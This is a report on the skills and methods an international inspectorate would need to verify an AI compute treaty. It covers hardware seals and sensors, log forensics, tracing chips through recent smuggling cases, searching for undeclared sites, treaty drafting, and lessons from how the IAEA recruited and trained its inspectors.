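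The IAEA puts seals on nuclear material. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* explains that each seal has a unique identifier and shows signs of tampering if opened. An AI inspectorate could seal server cabinets and the boxes around its own sensors. But seals work best on things that stay shut, and a site that replaces 90 chips a year would often have to open its cabinets. Each repair would need a record, and perhaps a witness or a camera, so that an inspector could tell the repair from a diversion. An evaluation researcher could compare seal numbers with a list almost at once, but recognising a well-made copy of a seal is specialist work.

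Data centres already have security cameras, but those belong to the host. Avellar and Grunewald recommend placing each camera in view of at least one other, so that the other records anybody who interferes with it. Each camera would contain a cryptographic certificate proving which device took the pictures. They are particularly worried that somebody could replace a live feed with AI-generated video. One safeguard is to ask staff on camera to do something unscripted, such as hold up a code. Another is to add laser scanners around the guarded equipment, because a cheat would then have to deceive two kinds of sensor.

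The cameras the IAEA uses are not sold commercially. Avellar and Grunewald found one off-the-shelf model that seemed suitable but could not confirm that it recorded the time and place in its files. An AI institute's red-teamers could help test such a product before the inspectorate bought several thousand, but they would need to work with a video engineer.

### Power and network readings

The off-chip layers use two kinds of separate device. Analog sensors record things like power use, temperature and electromagnetic signals, and network taps record some of the data passing between machines. Both can be added to chips already in use. The host would worry about spying, so Baker and colleagues want the devices to be as simple as possible, with an open design that both sides have examined.

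An electrical engineer would use the sensors to account for the site's computing. Baker and colleagues list three signs of hidden work: the declared jobs take longer than they should, the chips draw more power than the jobs need, or the detailed pattern of the readings doesn't fit the declared work. Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate implies that each chip draws about a kilowatt, so a hypothetical 5% error in a reading of 20 megawatts would be enough to conceal 1,000 chips. More precise results might require a sensor on every chip, and therefore millions of sensors worldwide. One per rack would be cheaper but less exact.

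Power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from other workloads such as climate simulations, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no published study of how often power-based detection raises a false alarm. Classifiers that combine power with other measurements have recognised AI training with 95% accuracy. Even if that rate held at an inspected site, they would mislabel about 50 jobs in every 1,000. Nobody has systematically tested them on deliberately disguised jobs, and Scher and Thiergart expect such classification to be difficult when a state disguises the jobs.

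A machine-learning specialist is useful here to estimate how long a declared job should take. A state could declare that a ten-day training run took twelve days and use the other two for something else. An engineer who has trained large models might be more likely to suspect the figure than an evaluator who has mostly tested finished models. Even for experts, Baker and colleagues list predicting a job's efficiency and power use as an unsolved research problem.

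The network engineer is responsible for the taps, which would ideally record the traffic between individual chips. Manufacturers often build that connection into proprietary hardware, however, and would have to redesign it to allow a tap. A tap between racks is easier to fit but records less. Encrypted traffic is useless to the inspectors unless the host shares the key, which could create a security risk.

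Limiting the connections between groups of chips, as Scher and Thiergart suggest, is a cruder method that may work sooner. In their example, 128 chips have fast links to one another but only a slow link to the rest of the site. A model can send out text over the slow link, but the group cannot take part efficiently in a larger training run. The method needs physical access and monitoring but no access to the host's code. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* also includes limits on connections among its possible measures. The engineer would trace cables, test switches and look for prohibited fast links. After a short course, an evaluation researcher could read the results but would probably miss a disguised link.

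The methods are at very different stages. The table combines assessments from Baker and colleagues, Scher and Thiergart, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. The most recent assessment dates from April 2026.

| Method | What exists | Main thing still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and installing cameras | Usable now, with access to the building | Protection against forged identities |
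| Power meter for the whole site | In ordinary use | Known error rates |
| Secure boot and Confidential Computing | Versions in some current chips | Security against a capable state |
| Signed certificates for each job | A limited open-source version | Proof that no certificate is absent |
| Sensors on racks or chips | Possibly suitable products | A reliable way to predict each job's readings |
| Taps between AI chips | Proposals | Suitable hardware and a way to analyse the data |
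| Computer cluster that both sides trust | Proposals | An actual cluster |

An inspectorate would have to rely mostly on the methods in the first two rows until the others are ready. Those two rows call for engineers and technicians more than machine-learning researchers.

### Reading a log and proving it complete

Readings taken during a visit reveal little about what happened before it, so inspectors would ask for logs. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* describes a scheme in which inspectors would use chip activity logs to check that chips had run only licensed code and stayed within the agreed limits. The paper also notes the obvious way to cheat, which is to falsify the logs.

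AI institute staff constantly interpret transcripts of their own tests, and they would need little training to follow the log of a declared training run. But a log that makes sense can still leave out a computing job or describe one falsely. A digital forensic examiner looks for such omissions and falsehoods by asking which machine produced the file, who could change it and which other records should agree with it.

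One way inspectors can check whether a log is complete is to add up the chip-hours. In a 30-day month, 20,000 chips have 14.4 million chip-hours available. If the logged jobs total 12.96 million, the 1.44 million unaccounted for would be enough to run 2,000 chips all month. The chips may have been idle or under repair for those hours, in which case the power readings should be lower. A cheat who expected this test would hide the gap by exaggerating the hours of genuine jobs.

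Inspectors could test for that by rerunning randomly chosen pieces of the declared work on a computer cluster that both sides trust. The results would match only approximately, so someone would have to judge whether a difference was ordinary variation or a sign of a false declaration. An evaluation researcher could start on this work almost immediately. But Baker and colleagues warn that a state might be able to construct data that passes a partial rerun without having done the full computation, and the tests for catching this are still under development.

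Rerunning also covers only the jobs on the list. Signed certificates have the same limit, and Baker and colleagues say they must be comprehensive as well as authentic. A signature can prove that a certificate came from a particular chip, but the state could delete the certificate of a forbidden job or prevent the chip from making one. Baker and colleagues outline a design in which secure boot is always on and the chip always produces a certificate. Even with that design, identifying disguised models and data remains a problem.

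The H100 already counts its operations and the data it moves. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes these counters as weak against a determined adversary, because Nvidia built them to find faults and people can access them through the chip's firmware (the low-level software that controls it). Better counters would take 18 months to four years to develop, according to an estimate the paper cites, and another four years to become widespread. Until then, the examiner would have to compare the host's logs with records the host does not control, such as readings from the inspectorate's own sensors.

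### Copying and keeping the evidence

A local administrator who exports the logs can choose what the inspectors get, so it is better for the examiner to copy them from the original machine with both sides present, changing nothing on it and noting any error in its clock. The examiner then calculates a hash of the copy, so that any later change can be detected, and both sides sign it.

The hash taken when an examiner copies the logs starts the chain of custody, the record of who has held a piece of evidence and whether it has changed. It cannot show whether the logs were altered before they were copied. If the host rewrote them a week earlier, the examiner will have an exact copy of the falsified logs. The inspectorate can detect such changes only if its own equipment hashes the logs continuously from the day they are written, so it must install that equipment well before any suspicion arises.

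Inspectors may also be unable to take the copy home. Logs and related files can reveal a company's training methods or a government's secrets, so the treaty would probably require managed access, meaning inspection under agreed limits that protect secrets unrelated to compliance. The draft treaty on superintelligence would allow more automated checks and less physical access for foreign inspectors at sensitive facilities. Baker and colleagues propose doing the analysis in a secured room, where the inspectorate supplies and guards the computers and the host controls what leaves, which might be only a "pass" or "fail" result.

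This protects the host well but leaves the inspectorate with a verdict and no evidence to show other governments. A possible compromise is to leave the copy in the building, sealed by both sides, and take away only the hash. If a dispute arose, the two sides could open the copy together and check it against the hash.

An evaluation researcher could learn the forms and the copying procedure in a few weeks. Some institute staff have also reconstructed incidents from records, which is valuable preparation. However, their colleagues did not try to discredit the evidence afterwards, whereas a forensic examiner would have learned to document each step in the expectation that someone would try to.

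The last task on site is to document the hardware. Avellar and Grunewald would have inspectors take photographs marked with the time and place, and keep them with screenshots of the matching inventory entries. The final report would list the chips checked, any discrepancies, the explanations offered and recommendations for further action. If 300 checks found three mismatched serial numbers, inspectors would have to compare them with the repair records in the report. At the replacement rate mentioned earlier, repairs should account for fewer than one mismatch in 300 even just before a quarterly update, so the inspectors would have good reason to ask for more checks before they left.

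## Headquarters skills: supply-chain tracing, intelligence analysis and legal drafting

Finding out whether a state has another data centre is mostly desk work, because an inspector can check every chip at one site without learning whether there are others. Tracers follow chips through the companies that buy and ship them, and intelligence analysts look for undeclared buildings. Lawyers write the procedures that let inspectors act on what the tracers and analysts find.

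### Following a batch of chips

Supply-chain tracing is a kind of bookkeeping. A tracer adds up the chips a country has made and imported, subtracts those it has exported or destroyed, and compares the result with the country's declaration. In an invented example, if factories and importers account for 500,000 chips, exporters and scrap dealers account for 50,000, and the state declares 430,000, someone has to look for the 20,000 missing from the declaration. The same calculation works for a single distributor or shipment.

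The start of the supply chain is the easiest part to watch because so few companies are involved. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and Taiwan's TSMC has about 90% of the market for the most advanced logic chips, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under that draft treaty, monitors would follow each new chip from the factory until it was installed at a declared site. They would need the same access to China's chip factories, which already make some notable AI chips.

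Chips are harder to follow once they change hands. In October 2026 American authorities arrested Greg Lui, the owner of the Californian company Earthmade Computer, on charges of smuggling more than $300 million of restricted hardware to China. He has not been convicted. The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) describes one batch of 27 servers from the indictment and shows what records a tracer works with.

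| Record | Content, according to the indictment | What a tracer would compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase order | 27 servers with H100 chips, about $7.6 million | The manufacturer's list of serial numbers |
| Packing list | Los Angeles area to Kuala Lumpur | Malaysian import records |
| Customer documents | Users in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore | A lease, a power contract and a visit |
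| Email to a Malaysian official | All 27 servers went on to China | Export and freight records |
| Bank records | More than $176 million in 2024 from two shipment companies in Malaysia, for the whole scheme | The business and owners of whoever paid |

The first two records agree, so an auditor who saw only those would have found nothing wrong. The United States did not require a licence for such a shipment to Malaysia at the time. The mismatch appears at the destination, where 27 servers arrived but cannot be found in any data centre. If each server held eight chips, as is common, the batch contained 216 chips.

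The payments are another lead. Shipping companies don't usually run data centres, so a tracer would want to know whose money it was. The email means a Malaysian official may have had the answer in his inbox while the American paperwork still looked correct, so a tracer needs contacts in other countries' customs services as well as access to databases.

EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes other ways to mislead anyone checking the records. In one case, the supposed buyer was a property company that had never completed a property deal. In another, Nvidia's markings were allegedly replaced at a Houston warehouse with those of a brand that doesn't exist, so a search of freight records for "Nvidia" would miss the equipment. Taiwanese prosecutors allege that 74 servers in a batch of 130 entered China. If the other 56 stayed where they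 were supposed to be, the buyer could have shown them to a visitor as proof of good faith.

Chips can also be used remotely from another country. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department added controls on some foreign data centres that give customers remote access to computing power, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A tracer can establish that chips are in Malaysia, for example, but needs the data centre operator's customer records to find out who is renting them.

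### When a mismatch becomes a lead

The Supermicro case, in which the defendants allegedly moved serial-number stickers onto dummy servers, shows how a tracer can find a problem without inspecting the hardware. A company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers between 2024 and 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, citing Bloomberg, identifies the buyer as the Bangkok company OBON. American officials think Nvidia should have noticed that OBON lacked the roughly 100 megawatts of data-centre space that so many servers would need.

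The officials' figure is plausible. At about $281,000 a server, the price in the Lui case, $2.5 billion would buy about 8,900 servers, or about 71,000 chips. At a kilowatt each, the chips would draw about 71 megawatts, and the order included newer models that use more power. Thailand had only a few hundred megawatts of AI data centres in operation, so a buyer with a site that size would have been well known.

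Nvidia rejects the inference. A spokesperson said that servers are assets which help a start-up raise money and secure data-centre space, so a company might reasonably buy them first and find a building later. A tracer can't dismiss this explanation just because it suits Nvidia. The next step is to ask the buyer for a lease and a power contract, then check them with the landlord and the electricity company.

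That second check is essential. According to Nonproarchive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), the indictment alleges that one defendant helped produce false leases to show that the buyer had enough space, and arranged for a "friendly" auditor. If so, the defendants expected to be asked about capacity and prepared false evidence.

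### How many investigators there are

The closest existing workforce is at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls. BIS has fewer than 200 special agents, about a dozen of them abroad, and has asked Congress for 290 more. These figures come from *New Revelations About Lutnick's Security Detail Put Commerce's Priorities Under Scrutiny* (2026), an article on the conservative news site RedState that draws on reporting by The Atlantic. The department says the number of agents has grown but has not said by how much. It acknowledges temporarily assigning some agents to guard the commerce secretary, and two former officials say three or four were assigned at a time.

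BIS completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in the 2025 fiscal year, nearly all of them after the goods had shipped, according to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*. Officers at American embassies and consulates carried out about 88% of them. If those officers are the dozen agents abroad, each made about 135 checks, or more than two a week, and chips were only one of many products they covered. At that rate, an officer can confirm that an address exists and that it contains boxes of the right kind, but has little time to test what is inside them.

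The Supermicro defendants allegedly prepared their dummy servers for this kind of check in December 2025. One of them, the broker Ting-Wei Sun, has since pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The company's co-founder, Wally Liaw, has pleaded not guilty, and the third defendant is still at large.

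Headquarters can also fail to act on good fieldwork. In CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*, a former official says that enforcement officers found suspicious activity at sites in Southeast Asia and that their directors did nothing about it. The sources are anonymous former staff, who may have grievances. But the public record supports part of their account, because the Commerce Department went more than a year without adding a company to its list of restricted buyers. RedState reports that when the department restricted Megaspeed, a Singapore company, in November 2026, it had been investigating since 2024.

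An inspectorate would probably recruit its tracers from customs services, export-control agencies, freight companies and banks' anti-money-laundering departments. AI institute staff could help by writing software that matches company names and serial numbers across millions of records, but they would be much less likely to know which freight documents are easy to forge or how a shell company hides its owner. The request for 290 more agents suggests that the governments with the best tracers are also short of them.

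National investigators also have powers that an inspectorate would lack. American prosecutors can obtain emails and bank records through the courts, whereas a treaty body gets only what the treaty provides. The draft treaty gives inspectors timely access to transport hubs and records, but suggests they might check samples of sales data rather than all of it. Inspectors could use a sample to find false records, but not to get the total needed for the bookkeeping.

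Even complete records from now on would leave past chip shipments very uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, according to CBS News. That range spans 1.3 million chips, so a tracer who began with China's total could easily overlook 20,000. Tracing would work much better for chips made after the treaty began, and the inspectorate would have to look for older ones by other means.

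### Searching for undeclared sites

Analysts can also look for buildings that could house the missing chips. According to Engadget, Bloomberg reported that operators in western China were building dozens of data centres with room for 115,000 restricted Nvidia processors. An analyst would connect this with the surplus of servers in Southeast Asia. Together the two observations suggest where to look, but neither proves smuggling, because the surplus might be a start-up's stock and the Chinese operators might have planned for chips they never obtained.

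Satellites are most useful for finding sites above the 10 megawatts that Koopmanschap and Barten mention, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Sites this large have electrical substations, heavy transmission lines and cooling equipment that shows up on thermal images. An operator could bury the power lines, but the digging would probably be visible in satellite images. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* says it is unclear how hard a site with 1,000 H100-equivalents would be to find, and that sites with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

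Other industries leave similar traces. The draft suggests that inspectors might visit every aluminium smelter to check that none has been converted into a secret data centre. An analyst could shorten the list first. Smelting a tonne of aluminium takes roughly 14 megawatt-hours of electricity, so a plant that draws 100 megawatts all year should produce about 63,000 tonnes. Transporting the raw material and metal by train or ship, and selling the metal, should leave records. If rail and sales records account for only 20,000 tonnes, about two-thirds of the electricity is unexplained. The plant may just be inefficient or selling metal off the books, but inspectors would have more reason to visit it.

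Ranking matters because the draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections in a country each year. Suppose a country has 1,000 large industrial buildings, two of which hide data centres, and a screening method flags both but also flags 5% of the others. Analysts would have about 52 suspect buildings, 50 of them innocent, and inspectors would need more than two and a half years to visit them all. The state would also have good reason to complain if inspectors found nothing on the first dozen visits.

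### One warehouse and two explanations

No public case exists of an undeclared AI data centre being discovered under a treaty, but a warehouse in the Supermicro affair has two competing explanations. The company's compliance staff counted 2,107 servers in an August 2025 audit, according to EconoTimes. Prosecutors say that the audited warehouse held dummy servers and that the real ones were already in China. But if Nvidia's account of how start-ups grow is right, servers filling a warehouse could also be stock waiting for a data centre.

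An analyst begins by asking what each explanation predicts.

| Evidence | If the servers are real stock | If the servers are dummies |
|---|---|---|
| A count of the boxes | Matches the records | Matches the records |
| Power use and thermal images | Very little, since nothing is switched on | Very little |
| Data-centre lease | The landlord confirms it | The landlord doesn't know of it |
| Outgoing freight | No matching shipments | Unmarked boxes leave for China |
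| A server chosen at random and switched on | Works | Doesn't work |

The first two rows, the count and the thermal image, can't help the analyst choose between the explanations, because both explanations predict the same result. They are probably the first things anyone would ask for, but the analyst should spend the available time on the last three rows. Of those, the test of a single server probably takes the fewest resources.

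Bayes' rule gives a way to weigh the answers. The odds of an explanation after a new piece of evidence are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the evidence is under each explanation:

odds after = odds before × P(evidence | dummies) ÷ P(evidence | real stock)

Suppose one such warehouse in ten contains dummies, so the odds are 1 to 9. The landlord has never heard of the lease, which would happen 80% of the time with dummies and 5% of the time with real stock. The likelihood ratio is therefore 16, which raises the odds to 16 to 9, or a probability of 64%. These numbers are invented, and an analyst would have to defend each one to colleagues.

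The analyst may next learn that the electricity company has no contract with the buyer either. A company without a building has no reason to sign a power contract, so this fact mostly repeats the first, and the probability should stay close to 64%. Treating it as independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 would wrongly raise the probability to about 95%. Analysts also have to notice when two reports have the same origin, as often happens with press coverage, where several outlets may be relaying one anonymous official.

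Benchmark researchers know Bayes' rule, and many could do this calculation faster than an intelligence officer, but they seldom have to work with evidence that an opponent may have selected for them. They can also repeat a test, whereas an analyst studying a warehouse has one set of photographs, may never get another, and has to consider who wanted them taken. Analysts decide what to collect next and have to tell ministers how sure they are before the evidence is complete. The British institute's auditing games are useful practice for this, although both teams work for the same employer and learn the answer at the end.

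### Interviews and whistleblowers

People who have worked inside a building can often establish facts that images don't show. Baker and colleagues include whistleblowers and staff interviews among their six layers of verification, but treat satellite images and open sources only as less robust supplements. Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, but their effectiveness is uncertain because it depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

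The chance that someone reports a hidden site rises with the number of people who know about it, by the same formula as for random chip checks. If n people know and each has a probability q of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 1 − (1 − q)^n. With 200 people, that chance is 87% if q is 1% and 18% if q is 0.1%. A government that picks its most loyal engineers and threatens their families lowers q for everyone at once, so the real figure could be lower still. But a large data centre needs electricians, cooling technicians and hardware suppliers as well as AI researchers, and it would be hard to choose all of them for loyalty.

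When such a person makes a report, the analyst has to establish whether they saw the chips or heard about them from a colleague, and whether they have a grudge or hope for a reward. It helps to ask about things that only a real witness would know. A cooling technician, for example, should be able to say how much heat the plant can remove, which the analyst can compare with the size of the equipment on the roof. Two technicians interviewed separately should give similar answers, but identical wording may mean that somebody prepared them.

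The draft treaty would allow American and Chinese officials to interview researchers who used to work on restricted topics. The researcher's home state could oversee the interview to prevent misconduct, but few people would reveal a state secret in front of an official from their own government. An interviewer might still learn something from a refusal to answer, or from two accounts that contradict each other.

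Prosecutors have more to bargain with than an inspectorate would. Sun's plea agreement requires him to give information and testimony if prosecutors ask for it, according to EconoTimes, and he has not yet been sentenced. An inspectorate could not offer a lighter sentence, so it would have to rely on protecting whistleblowers. The draft would void confidentiality agreements that stop people from reporting violations, prohibit retaliation, and have governments offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

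However, Article X of the draft undermines these promises. It requires the treaty's technical body to keep a whistleblower's identity secret unless disclosure is strictly necessary, but also to give the United States and China all the information it receives, unfiltered. A Chinese or American engineer who reported a hidden data centre could therefore expect the report to reach their own government. A lawyer would have to add an exception for anything that could identify a source, and decide who applies it. The rules for secret intelligence from governments would need similar care.

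### From a treaty clause to an inspector's instructions

Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation, wrote this draft to advocate stopping governments and companies from building superintelligence. They acknowledge that the political will for this doesn't yet exist. The draft is useful here because it contains full treaty articles, with definitions and deadlines, so it is possible to test how they would work.

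In Article VII, states accept "continuous on-site verification of total chip usage" at declared sites. The article lists possible methods, including inspectors, cameras and power measurements, and leaves the choice to the technical body. This is sensible for a treaty, since the methods will change. But an inspector at the gate at seven in the morning can't do much with it. A working procedure might look like this:

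1. The team leader gives the site manager a written list of the halls the team will visit.
2. The manager provides an escort within 30 minutes. If the escort is late, the team records the delay and the reason given.
3. The team draws 300 serial numbers at random from the latest register and checks those chips.
4. If the manager refuses entry to a room to protect a secret, the team seals the door and measures the power going in.
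5. Both sides sign the record, and either may add comments.

These steps are only an illustration, but each settles a question that Article VII leaves open. Thirty minutes should be long enough to fetch an escort from another building but too short to empty a hall. The fourth step is a simple form of managed access that lets the team learn whether a secret room is using two kilowatts or two megawatts. Without it, the manager could end the inspection by declaring every room secret. The lawyer would have to ask someone who has run a data centre whether one room's power supply can be measured.

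Deadlines need the same attention. Article V requires at least 14 days' notice of any planned transfer of AI chips, even within a country, and the technical body must approve the transfer first. Operators can't predict individual chip failures two weeks ahead, so if the spare is in another building, they would have to leave the slot empty for two weeks or argue that the replacement is an emergency, which the article limits to safety and security. A lawyer who knew how often chips fail could exempt replacements within a declared site, provided that the operator kept the broken chip for inspectors. The draft already treats broken chips as working ones until the technical body certifies their destruction.

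The state must grant access to a suspected site within 24 hours of the call for a challenge inspection. The article doesn't specify whether access means the front gate or the hall with the chips. Until the inspectors get in, officials from other states may watch the site and search people and vehicles as they leave. The larger difficulty is that the Executive Council must first approve each challenge inspection by consensus. Its first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself. This is a political choice that the inspectorate's procedures couldn't fix.

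Findings need careful wording because the draft treaty attaches heavy consequences to them. Under Article II, any unauthorised AI development that breaks the treaty's limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence. An inspector who writes "the state concealed 14 chips" is alleging intent, which may be impossible to prove, whereas both sides can check the statement "the register lists 200 chips in this hall and the team counted 214". The report should also distinguish between finding no violation and being unable to look, since a government will be tempted to present the second as the first. Evaluation researchers are used to stating uncertainty and would probably learn this style quickly, but they would need a lawyer to tell them which words have a special meaning in the treaty.

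### Testing the words "physically co-located"

The draft's most important definition is "covered chip cluster", because states must declare these clusters and accept monitoring of them. A covered chip cluster is any set of AI chips with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s. Chips count together if they are "physically co-located", have a fast enough connection, or work together on a job. The draft doesn't define "physically co-located", though it gives three eight-chip servers in the same building as an example of a covered cluster.

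| Case | H100s | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| Three university departments in one building, each with an eight-chip server | 24 | Yes |
| Ten firms renting rooms in one building, each with an eight-chip server | 80 | Yes, though no firm may know the total |
| Two sheds 100 metres apart with 16 chips each and no fast connection | 32 | Unclear |
| A warehouse with 2,107 boxed eight-chip servers | 16,856 | Yes, though none of them is running |

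A distributor would have to declare the chips in its warehouse, which unexpectedly helps the inspectorate. The main problem is that if "co-located" means "in the same building", a state could keep 10,000 chips in 625 sheds on one industrial estate without declaring any. The draft prohibits splitting up chips to evade the rules, but inspectors would then have to prove why the owner built so many sheds.

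A lawyer could replace the phrase with a distance, such as 500 metres. An inspector can measure that on a map, but people could avoid the rule by building at 510 metres. Counting all chips under one owner's control would prevent this, but it would lead to arguments about who really owns each shed, which the tracers would have to investigate. The best rule is probably to count the chips together if either test is met. This would cover some harmless owners, such as a university with small clusters around its campus, so the treaty would need a quick way to exempt them.

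The same definitions have smaller problems. A covered cluster has more than 16 H100-equivalents, while Article V describes unmonitored chips as those with less than 16. Exactly 16, the total in two ordinary eight-chip H100 servers, falls into neither group. The number 15,824 also appears twice with different meanings. It is the performance of one H100 in a unit that multiplies speed by the length of the numbers in bits, and the performance of sixteen H100s in a unit that doesn't. An inspector who confused the two units would be wrong by a factor of sixteen. These faults are normal in a first draft, and an evaluation researcher might spot the second one sooner than a lawyer would.

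### Site documents and a general manual

The draft is still missing many details, which its bracketed notes leave to an annex. The nuclear organisations offer two ways to supply them. The IAEA has a general safeguards agreement with each state and then negotiates a facility attachment for each nuclear site, which specifies details such as where inspectors take their measurements. For a data centre, the equivalent could name the meters, camera positions and doors that matter in that building, so the inspectors and the operator would settle most arguments before the first visit. But every new site needs another negotiation, which a reluctant state can drag out.

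Facility attachments only work for declared sites. The CTBTO has to prepare to inspect a suspicious explosion anywhere, so it needs one operational manual that would work in a desert or on a mountain. States are drafting the manual now but can formally adopt it only once the treaty is in force. An AI inspectorate would probably need a facility attachment for each declared data centre and a general manual for challenge inspections of smelters, warehouses and any other sites its analysts identify.

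Lawyers can't write such a manual alone. The CTBTO rehearsed an inspection in a large field exercise in 2008, twelve years after states agreed on the treaty, and reviews of the exercise found many parts of the system that still needed work. According to the *Report of On-Site Inspection Workshop-16*, published by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, the staff responsible for on-site inspections lacked the expertise to develop some of these parts, including radioactive gas detection, infrared imaging, data communications, and health and safety. The workshop's participants suggested hiring more staff or borrowing "cost-free experts", whose governments keep paying them. An AI institute could lend people on those terms to help write the rules on training runs and model tests, but the inspectorate would have to find its electrical engineers and customs specialists elsewhere.

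## How the IAEA recruited, trained and retrained its inspectors

The IAEA's safeguards division, set up in 1958, started with no inspectors. A year later it had five professionals and two secretaries, but no safeguards agreements and nothing to inspect. Grumm's *IAEA safeguards*, a 1987 history by a former head of the safeguards department, covers these early years. The agency first had to recruit for a profession that did not exist, and after 1991 it had to retrain its inspectors because the job had changed.

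### The first inspectors

The early staff spent their time working out what inspections were for and how to carry them out. In 1961 the Board of Governors, the group of states that oversees the agency, approved the first legal conditions for safeguards. These conditions covered only reactors with a thermal power of up to 100 megawatts. Inspectors made their first visit in 1962, to a research reactor in Norway.

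Bernard Sharpe, a British physicist, joined in 1964. He had worked on ammunition production and isotope separation for the Ministry of Supply, and then on health and safety for the UK Atomic Energy Authority. He later took charge of safeguards in the Americas and Africa. One career is not much evidence about the other inspectors, but his fits the hiring rules the agency published later, which favoured people who had worked at nuclear facilities.

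By 1970 the department had 70 staff, including 40 inspectors, who made 172 inspections in 22 states that year. That was about four inspections each, which left them time for other work. According to Grumm, the department was also negotiating facility attachments, developing inspection methods and training its staff.

The inspectors also had to apply rules whose key terms were not yet fully defined. In 1970 the Board approved a model agreement for members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, with terms such as "significant quantity" and "timely detection". Staff and outside advisers took several years to turn these terms into numbers that an inspector could use. An AI inspectorate would have the same problem if its treaty left "physically co-located" undefined.

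The workload grew quickly after Euratom (the European Atomic Energy Community) and Japan ratified the treaty in 1975 and 1976. Between 1970 and the end of 1980, the number of main nuclear facilities the agency was responsible for rose nearly fivefold, from about 84 to 410, but the number of inspectors only tripled, to 120. Grumm admits that for a while the agency could not recruit and train people fast enough. By 1986 each inspector was making nearly 11 inspections a year.

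### Ten weeks and a reactor

The IAEA created a Training Section in 1980, 18 years after its first inspection, to train new inspectors and retrain existing ones. The IAEA Bulletin (2001), the agency's magazine, describes the programme as it was two decades later.

New inspectors began with a ten-week course, which brought people with very different careers to a common level. They learned how the nuclear fuel cycle works, from making fuel to dealing with it after use, and what the agency was legally obliged to do. They then practised checking a facility's books against the material it has (material accountancy), using seals and cameras (which the agency calls containment and surveillance), and using instruments that identify and measure nuclear material without damaging it.

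The recruits then did an exercise at a light-water reactor, the most common kind of power reactor. They audited its records, checked fresh and spent fuel, and wrote a report as they would after a real inspection. After that, they went into the field with experienced colleagues. Within a year or two, they took further courses on measurement and on more complicated facilities.

Ten weeks of training was enough because the recruits already knew a great deal. Candidates for grade P-3, the usual starting grade for an inspector, needed a relevant degree and at least six years' experience in the nuclear field, preferably in running nuclear facilities. Grade P-4 required ten years. The agency also asked for experience of national or international safeguards.

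At the end of 2000 there were 213 designated inspectors. (Designation is the procedure by which a named inspector is approved to inspect a given state.) The IAEA Bulletin breaks the inspectors down by background:

| Background | Share of inspectors |
|---|---|
| Nuclear physics and related sciences | 26% |
| Nuclear engineering | 20% |
| Chemistry and related sciences | 14% |
| Chemical and metallurgical engineering | 9% |
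| Mechanical engineering | 7% |
| Electrical and electronic engineering | 6% |
| Other engineering | 7% |
| Accounting, economics, business and other fields | 7% |

The figures add up to 96%, and the magazine gives no breakdown for the other 4%. About half of the inspectors were engineers of some kind. Very few were accountants, although auditing accounts was a large part of the job, so the agency evidently found it easier to teach engineers bookkeeping than to hire accountants and teach them nuclear engineering.

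An AI inspectorate that followed this example would first hire people who had run data centres or built servers, then teach them to inspect. AI institute staff know more about models than about buildings, so a ten-week course would leave them less prepared to inspect than it left a reactor engineer.

### Retraining after 1991

In 1991 the discovery of a secret nuclear weapons programme in Iraq exposed a weakness in this training. An inspector could account for every declared kilogram of nuclear material in a country and still miss an undeclared programme. The US Government Accountability Office's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2005) calls the change that followed a radical departure. The agency started to assess a country's nuclear activities as a whole, so inspectors had to look for anything the country had left out of its declarations.

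The Training Section began an "enhanced curriculum" for this work, starting with a week-long seminar on the new system and continuing with courses on specific skills. The last column of the table gives the closest task under an AI treaty.

| Course | What inspectors learned | Closest AI task |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental sampling | To plan, collect and handle swipe samples, which can pick up traces of undeclared material | Copying logs without altering them |
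| Proliferation indicators | To recognise signs of a hidden nuclear programme | Spotting cooling or power equipment that a site shouldn't need |
| Enhanced observational skills | To notice, remember and interpret details during a visit | Comparing a data hall with its drawings |
| Satellite imagery awareness | To understand satellite images as a source | Using an analyst's report on a suspicious building |
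| Complementary access | To prepare, conduct and report visits under new inspection rights | A challenge inspection |
| State evaluation | To combine all the information about a country in one report | Weighing chip records, images and interviews together |

The observation course shows how practical the teaching was. Inspectors already had a course on what to look for, but the Training Section decided that they also needed to practise observing. In individual and group exercises, they studied buildings and equipment and judged whether these matched a state's declaration. The course would suit AI inspectors with few changes.

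Environmental sampling had proved useful early. After North Korea allowed inspections in 1992, samples from equipment at its declared sites indicated that it might have separated much more plutonium than it had said, and continued until much later. Inspectors could learn to collect such samples in a short course, but specialists had to analyze them in a laboratory.

The agency divided the work on satellite images in a similar way. Inspectors took a course in "awareness", while the agency set up two new offices that concentrated mainly on satellite images and on open sources such as scientific papers and trade publications. GAO found that analysts were hard to recruit. Because imagery work is sensitive, a candidate's government might have to approve the move, and the agency sometimes couldn't offer a competitive salary.

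An AI inspectorate that retrained its staff would still have to hire forensic examiners, just as the IAEA had to hire imagery analysts.

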